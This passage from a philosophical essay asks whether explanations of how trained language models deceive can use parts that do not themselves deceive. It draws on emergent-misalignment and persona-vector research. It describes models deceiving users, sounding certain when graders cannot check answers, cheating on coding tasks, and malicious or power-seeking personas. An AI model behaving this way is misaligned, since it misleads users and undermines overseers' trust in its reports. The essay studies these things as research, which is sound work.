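The exclusion objection goes further than Ludwig's because it says that present causes leave no causal role for historical ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such arguments rest on the premises that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause and that such effects do not routinely have a second, independent cause. Philosophers first used these premises against souls, but they apply neatly to a network, because anyone with the weights and the input text can calculate the output.

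One common reply is that causes at different levels need not compete. If Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, but she has only one injury. This is a good reply for circuits, which are made of smaller parts much as Gus is. It is weaker for content, because the accidental network has all of A's activations but, if Dretske is right, none of A's content.

Dretske himself replies that the weights and the history explain different things. In some old towns, a street curves because it once followed a city wall that is now gone. Drivers turn the wheel because the street curves. The wall has no effect on them today, but it explains why the street curves, so the two explanations are compatible.

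The objector can make the same argument about training, since each change to the weights also followed from numbers and no lie acted on the network. But a list of all these changes would not show that a different collection of passages about liars would have led to much the same connection, or help us predict what would happen if developers trained another network from different random weights. To predict that, we have to know what the passages had in common, which is that people in them were lying.

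Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, thinks that Dretske concedes too much by agreeing that only what is inside a system can trigger its behaviour. In his example, a man wants charcoal briquettes for his grill but could not recognise one, so he finds a dealer in the phone book and relies on the dealer to know what briquettes are. Lalor argues that the power of the man's desire depends partly on the phone book and the dealer, so it is not all in his brain. The objector could answer that the dealer helps explain why the man came home with briquettes, but not why his finger pressed a particular key on the phone. That seems right, though we often want to explain the fact about the briquettes.

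### Shea on success, Egan on glosses

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives such facts a larger role in explanation. Shea thinks we need content to explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task that evolution, learning or a similar process has shaped it to do. Suppose an email assistant correctly warns a user that a message is fraudulent. Its weights and activations explain why it printed the warning, but not why the warning was correct, because that depends on who sent the message. If the assistant relied on a feature that correctly represented the message as fraudulent, we can explain why it protected the user.

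One could object that "the feature correlates with fraud" explains the success just as well. Shea's best reply is that a feature correlates with many things, such as bad spelling and requests for money, and content picks out the correlation that the success depends on. This changes what we should expect, because a feature that only tracks bad spelling will miss a well-written fraud. If the feature tracks fraud instead, a harmless misspelled message should not activate it, and we can call it an error if it does.

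Shea's theory also relies on history, because it requires some process to have given the assistant its task. So the accidental network would have no content at first on his view either. But his theory allows content to be relevant to the present, since it can explain why a warning today was right.

Frances Egan disagrees that content belongs in the theory. In her view, a computational theory of a mechanism specifies which mathematical function the mechanism computes and how. Theorists then add an "intentional gloss", which describes what the mechanism's states represent in the world, to show how computing this function helps with the task they wanted to explain. In a well-known theory of vision, for example, an early stage of processing applies a mathematical filter to the pattern of light on the retina. The claim that this stage detects edges is part of the gloss, because the same filter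 might do something quite different for a creature in other surroundings, and the mathematics would not change.

Knoll lists Egan among the philosophers who would eliminate content, but Egan still sees a use for the gloss. Without it, we might know every calculation a network performs and still not see what any of them has to do with fraud. Egan's view also avoids the problem the two networks pose for Dretske. If A and B do the same work for the same users, we can give them the same gloss, regardless of how B got its weights.

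One reply to Egan is that theorists cannot choose a gloss freely, because the feature correlates with fraud and not with bridges, and training depended on that correlation whether or not anyone noticed. Egan can accept this and still ask what makes the content *fraud* rather than *text that reads like fraud*. The example of the bird and its butterflies suggests that correlations and history may leave several candidates for the content, and perhaps we choose between them based on what we want to know. In *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, Morgan and Piccinini (2017) side with realists like Dretske and Shea, who think that content is more than a useful way of talking. But they add that some systems without minds, such as plants, have representations, so even a realist cannot infer from a feature's content that the model thinks.

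### What the content of a part can explain

We can combine these results in a case that involves deception. Suppose that developers train a model by rewarding answers that human graders find convincing. One feature is active when the grader has no way to check the answer, and it makes the model sound more certain. Someone might then say:

> This feature makes the model sound certain because it represents that nobody can check.

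This fails the deletion test as an account of how the feature works now. If we replace "represents that nobody can check" with a description of the feature's activations and connections, we can still predict the same effects of changing them.

This account of why the feature has this effect may be true and informative. Sounding certain earned a reward mostly when the graders could not catch a mistake, so training connected this feature, rather than another, to the words that express certainty. We could not learn this from the weights alone, and the developers could not learn from them that giving the graders a way to check answers might prevent the problem in their next model. Following Ludwig, we should strictly say that the feature *indicated* that nobody could check, but the explanation must still include what it indicated. The account does not require the feature to want anyone to believe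 anything, so it does not explain deception by appealing to a part that deceives.

Such a claim about a real model requires evidence about the model's training as well as its present activations. Developers often save copies of a network during training, and researchers could use these to find out whether the feature already correlated with uncheckable questions when its connection to certainty began to grow. They could also train a second network with graders who can check everything. If a feature for uncheckable questions became connected to certainty there too, its content would not be the reason for the connection.

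## Where does the requirement fail for trained networks?

Dretske took his examples from kitchens and television kits, where someone chooses the parts and puts them together. Nobody does this for a neural network, so his requirement might fail in two ways. A good explanation of how a network deceives might have to rely on a part that already deceives, which would show that the requirement is false. Or the requirement might be impossible to meet in practice, because the only explanations without such a part are too long for anyone to follow. Otherwise, an explanation that breaks the requirement is just unfinished.

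### A recipe that nobody wrote

Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it. Researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat any experiment and change any part of a network, and still not know how it works.

The training procedure looks like a recipe whose ingredients are a network with random weights, a large collection of text, a measure of error and a rule for changing the weights. Anyone with enough computers can follow it and produce a model that can deceive people. Apart from the text, which raises a separate problem, none of the ingredients can deceive anyone. Training therefore meets Dretske's requirement as stated, but we learn almost nothing from it about how the model deceives.

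A network's training program is even less informative than the manual Dretske's son used for his television. The manual showed which component went where, and an electrical engineer could have worked out from it how the set produced a picture. The same training program will produce a network that translates from one collection of text and one that writes sonnets from another, so reading the program won't show how either network works.

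A gardener who grows tomatoes from seed is in a similar position. Her instructions are reliable, but they don't explain how a leaf makes sugar. Botanists learned that by studying leaves, even though nobody had designed them. Nobody designed the human mind either, yet Dretske wanted a recipe for it. His requirement applies to our account of a thing, whether or not anyone had that account when the thing came into existence.

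We could test such an account by building a network from it. For example, one circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku led from a user's hint to a false cosine. If researchers have described this circuit correctly, a programmer should be able to set the weights of a small network by hand so that it registers the hint, divides it by five and writes the result where the cosine belongs. This network would mislead people in the same way, though none of its parts would mislead anyone. If it failed on hints that the original could handle, the description would be incomplete.

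Nobody knows whether this is possible for more complicated capacities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases, and they think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. They also accept that some networks have only memorised answers or picked up faulty rules of thumb. For now, we cannot explain many of the capacities that training produces, which is a reason to keep looking for explanations rather than give up the requirement.

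### A persona that was already there

People who make a misbehaving model often start from one that someone else has trained. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

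Insecure code contains no views on politics or dinner guests, so the model presumably already had most of what it needed to give those answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for what was already there. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, and compared the features' activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with each of the thousand features whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

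The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

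Other researchers have found *persona vectors*, which are directions that correspond to character traits. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations:

> v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without it)

For example, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does this for 53 traits, and tests for evil by asking what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that in 2025 Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for seven traits, including evil and sycophancy, from two small models. The vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and steering with them could control the change.

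To test more directly whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf computed this difference as a direction for each of four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and the directions overlapped heavily.

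Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, which reduced the resulting share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When the original directions were added to a model that had never been fine-tuned, up to 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned.

These numbers come from one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so some of the protection may have come from preventing the training from working. Nadaf also started from a model that developers had already trained as an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show where the structure came from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests that this structure forms earlier. It found that persona vectors change most near the beginning of pretraining,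 when a model only learns to predict text.

### What the persona explains

It is circular to explain how a model can deceive by saying that fine-tuning strengthened a deceptive persona it already had. But Wang and colleagues wanted to know why narrow fine-tuning had such broad effects. They were asking what triggered misbehavior that the model was already capable of, and the persona is a good answer to that question. Their experiments therefore do not show that Dretske's requirement is false.

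The persona vector itself doesn't have the capacity. Beckmann and Butlin call persona vectors "gateway features" because they give access to many chains of inference that are already in the weights. Steering with them works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, presumably because earlier layers have already determined which inferences the network makes. In Nadaf's model, a direction is a list of 5,120 numbers, and adding the same list to a network with different weights would probably produce nonsense. An explanation of deception may therefore cite a persona vector, but it also has to explain the inferences that the vector gives access to.

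*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) made limited progress towards this by comparing an "evil" vector with more specific features. The vector pointed partly in the same direction as features for violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures. But every similarity was below 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so most of the vector remained unexplained.

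Another gap is that most of these experiments measured malice, not deceit. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes but not make more false statements, while amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Their evidence about deception comes mainly from a separate experiment, in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more deceptive. The toxic persona feature was more active in one such model, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test. The feature is therefore a useful warning sign, but this doesn't show that it caused the deception.

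### Is a represented deceiver a deceiver?

Wang and colleagues think the toxic persona feature represents a simulated character. If that character lies, the network seems to contain a small deceiver after all.

A novelist can work out a swindler's lies without lying to anyone, because the victims exist only in the story. The same is true of a network that represents the swindler while summarising the novel. It is different if the swindler's words go to a real person. Deceiving someone by email is more like calculating than like raining, since a simulated calculator gives real answers but a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. If a network works out what a swindler would write to a particular pensioner, and he receives the message, believes it and pays, he loses his money even if the swindler was simulated.

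In that case the pensioner was deceived by the running network, or by the character it produces, rather than by the feature. The message misled him because the network used its representation of him to choose words he would believe. We still have to explain how it chose them. A feature that represents a swindler can be part of that explanation, just as a novelist's idea of a swindler can help explain how she writes his lines.

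Beckmann and Butlin give some evidence that a model can represent a character more or less deeply. They distinguish a *role*, which may be superficial, from a *persona*, a stable set of dispositions. A helpful assistant that plays Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced Voldemort more deeply does not. Playing a historical figure leaves a model's representations of truth mostly intact, while emergent misalignment changes them more widely.

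This last result makes it harder to say when a persona is lying. If a persona changes what the network represents as true, the model may say something false while representing it as true. Under the richer definition, that would be a mistake rather than a lie, even if the persona is malicious. Researchers would have to check what the network represents as true while the persona is active, because a truth probe trained on the ordinary assistant might be inaccurate.

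### Cutting out a smaller network

A much larger part than a feature might have the whole capacity. According to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", large networks contain sparse subnetworks that can match the performance of the whole. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for subnetworks that produce particular personas. They gave each weight w a score

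> S = |w| · a

where a is the average size of the activation that the weight acts on when the model reads examples of the persona. They then kept the highest-scoring weights for each output of a layer and set the others to zero, without any further training.

Another version of the method looks for weights that distinguish opposite personas. On a test of power-seeking, the best subnetwork it found in Llama 2 13B scored 56.5 percent, compared with 41 percent for the full model with a suitable prompt and 64 percent for the full model after fine-tuning. On a test involving hallucination, the subnetwork scored 96 percent, the prompted model 58.5 percent and the fine-tuned model 97.5 percent.

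Suppose researchers found a subnetwork that deceived people as well as the full model did. Saying that the model deceives because it contains this subnetwork would not explain how it deceives, since the subnetwork has the same capacity we are trying to explain. The discovery would still be useful, as isolating morphine from opium was, because it would show which weights we could ignore. We could then look for a still smaller subnetwork with the same capacity.

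This search has to end, because a network has only finitely many weights. For any test of deception that a network with no weights would fail, we can pick a subnetwork with the fewest weights among those that pass. Every smaller subnetwork inside it fails, so none of its parts has the capacity to deceive. We can't be sure that magnetism has an explanation in terms of parts that aren't magnetic, but for a network that can deceive, we can always reach parts that fail the test.

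The argument doesn't show how to find the smallest subnetwork or how its weights work together. It also depends on where we set the pass mark. If the smallest subnetwork only just passes, removing one weight might leave a part that only just fails and is only slightly worse at deceiving. An explanation therefore has to include what the parts do, not just the fact that each of them failed a test.

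The subnetworks that Ye and colleagues found for introverted and extraverted personas differed by only about 1.3 percent on average, and for some pairs of personality types the method could not distinguish the model's behaviour under one type from its behaviour under the other. These subnetworks do not look like separate little people. A subnetwork may also do something that its weights never did in the full model, because the researchers use examples of a persona to decide which weights to keep. To show that the full model relies on this subnetwork, they would have to change those weights within the full model and see whether the persona changes.

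### The queen that came out early

Dennett described a chess program that, according to a critic, thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program encoded the idea that the queen should come out early. Dennett calls it *tacit* representation when something is true of a whole system but no single part encodes it.

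This might happen in a chess program that scores a position by counting the squares its pieces can move to. After each side moves its king's pawn two squares, the white queen can reach four squares from its starting place, but it could reach 13 from h5, at the side of the board. The king's knight's usual first move only raises that knight's count from three to five, and it blocks the queen's path. The program will therefore often bring its queen out, although it has no rule about when queens should move.

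The Google DeepMind researcher who questioned lists of features also gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program. It may choose one move over another because it has searched many moves ahead and found that the first leads to better positions on average. We can say that it knows the move is better. Some variable presumably records the chosen move, but not the reasons for it. Those are spread over the whole search, and there may be no place in the program where we could read them off.

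Neither example counts against Dretske's requirement. The rule about available squares helps to explain why the queen comes out early, but it doesn't itself favour early queen moves. Tacit states make the requirement easy to meet, because no part has the state we want to explain. They are a problem for anyone who expects a *simple correspondence*, in which one internal variable matches the state. A researcher who looked for an "early queen" feature would not find one, and might wrongly conclude that the program doesn't tend to bring its queen out early.

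The same thing could happen with misleading answers. A shopping assistant might learn from customers' ratings to mention a product's good points first and to stop after about a hundred words. Customers would then often end up believing that a product had no faults, though no part of the model represented that belief or aimed at it. The assistant deceives them on the weaker definition, but not on the richer one unless what it says also depends on what it expects them to believe. That dependence could be tacit too, if it came from the way many parts work together.

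### How could anyone show that a state is tacit?

Failing to find a state doesn't prove that the network lacks it, since researchers may have probed the wrong layer, or the network may encode the state in a form that the probe can't detect. Researchers could first test their method on a network in which they had planted a similar state. If the method found the planted state but nothing in the network they were studying, that would be stronger evidence that the studied network lacks the state.

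They would also need an account of the behaviour that leaves out the state and correctly predicts the exceptions. A chess program with an explicit preference for early queen moves should bring the queen out even when this gives its pieces fewer squares to move to, while one that only counts squares should not. We could test the shopping assistant with a product that has two good points and six serious faults. An assistant with only the two habits would run out of good points and start listing faults, while one that aimed to hide the faults would find something else to say.

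Interventions can provide further evidence. If the program moves its queen early because it counts squares, changing the count will also change how it moves its bishops and rooks, so we can't remove only the early queen moves this way. If we could remove them without changing the rest of the program's play, the tendency would probably depend on something more specific than the count.

### Too many mechanisms, or none that is short

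The paper that splits strategic deception into five capacities mentions two other ways there might be no simple correspondence. One is redundancy, where a network represents the same fact in three slightly different ways, perhaps depending on how the question is phrased. Redundancy differs from tacit representation because each of the three versions could be explicit.

Nadaf reports a possibly similar case, in which three different edits to a misaligned model's weights failed to remove its disposition. After one of them, misalignment returned at the same dose as before, and about 97 percent of the structure that carried it had re-formed. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that models often behave much as before when someone removes entire layers. They conclude that we can learn far less from single components than from the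 organisation between them.

Organisation is already part of a mechanistic explanation, though, and a part with a backup can still matter. If a network has several mechanisms for deceiving people, we will need several explanations, and each can meet Dretske's requirement. We should then be careful with the phrase "the deception circuit", since someone who disabled one circuit might believe they had solved the problem.

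The other possibility is *irreducible complexity*, where nobody can predict what a system will do without simulating it in detail. The usual example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. If deception arose from a network's weights in this way, a complete list of the weights might be the only account of it. That would satisfy the rule about parts, but people might never have the kind of recipe Dretske wanted.

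Even the Game of Life has patterns we can understand without following each cell. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. So a capacity may have a useful explanation despite complicated interactions among the smallest parts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large models are probably too complex to explain briefly. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, we could have built a far smaller model. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but an explanation of one capacity doesn't have to replace the model. Weather forecasts need enormous computers, yet a sea breeze on a hot afternoon has a short explanation: the land warms faster than the water, the air above the land rises, and cooler air moves in from the sea.

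A simple explanation of how a system works may not predict what it will do in a particular case. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that simple accounts leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are. This is a serious problem for catching every instance of deception, but a smaller one for understanding how a typical instance works.

### Lies learned from people

Developers train models on text from people, and some of it is by or about people who deceive each other. GPT-4o presumably learned from such text to represent the dubious characters that activate its toxic persona feature. Even the helpful assistant seems to be based partly on characters in this text, since *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links it to a direction that appears to encode character archetypes. After this first stage of training, human graders often reward some answers over others. Models contribute too, as in Wang and colleagues'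 experiments, where GPT-4o wrote the bad advice for fine-tuning and graded the answers.

Dretske's ban on using anyone else's thoughts as an ingredient seems to forbid all this. In the passage that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi quotes, he compares using them to making "one person's candy out of another person's candy". By the same reasoning, training a model on the words of liars does not explain how deception is possible, because the liars' own deception would still need explaining.

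The people who wrote the training text are not parts of the network. Their text helps explain where the network's capacity to deceive came from, but a circuit that selects misleading statements can meet the requirement regardless of who wrote the lies that helped shape it.

Dretske's worry that a machine's states may depend on our interpretation does concern the present, and it certainly applies to the names we give to a network's parts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from only a description of the trait. For evil, *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists a prompt that calls for malice and a focus on causing suffering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that evil answers rarely involved harming people for the sake of an ideal or attacking them out of wounded pride, and it attributes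 this partly to the prompts. So the name "evil" may reflect what the researchers asked for as much as what the network represents.

It is less clear whether a state's *content* is borrowed when human judgments helped to shape the state. Suppose graders reward answers they consider honest, and a feature comes to track honesty as a result. The feature could be about honesty only because the graders were thinking about honesty. But an experimenter also chose what Dretske's rat would be rewarded for, and Dretske still credits the rat with a belief of its own, because its internal state could acquire its role without anyone interpreting it. The same could be true of the feature shaped by the graders. Even so, that feature might indicate what graders *call* honest, just as the rat's state might indicate only that food is available.

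Developers could try to produce a deceptive model without using anyone else's deception as an ingredient. They would remove every lie, and every description of a lie, from the training text, then train the model in a game it wins more often when another player has false beliefs. If the model learned to choose statements because of the false beliefs they would cause, studying its circuits as it learned might show how deception can arise from simpler capacities. But people with beliefs and desires would still have written the text, so the experiment would not provide a recipe for belief.
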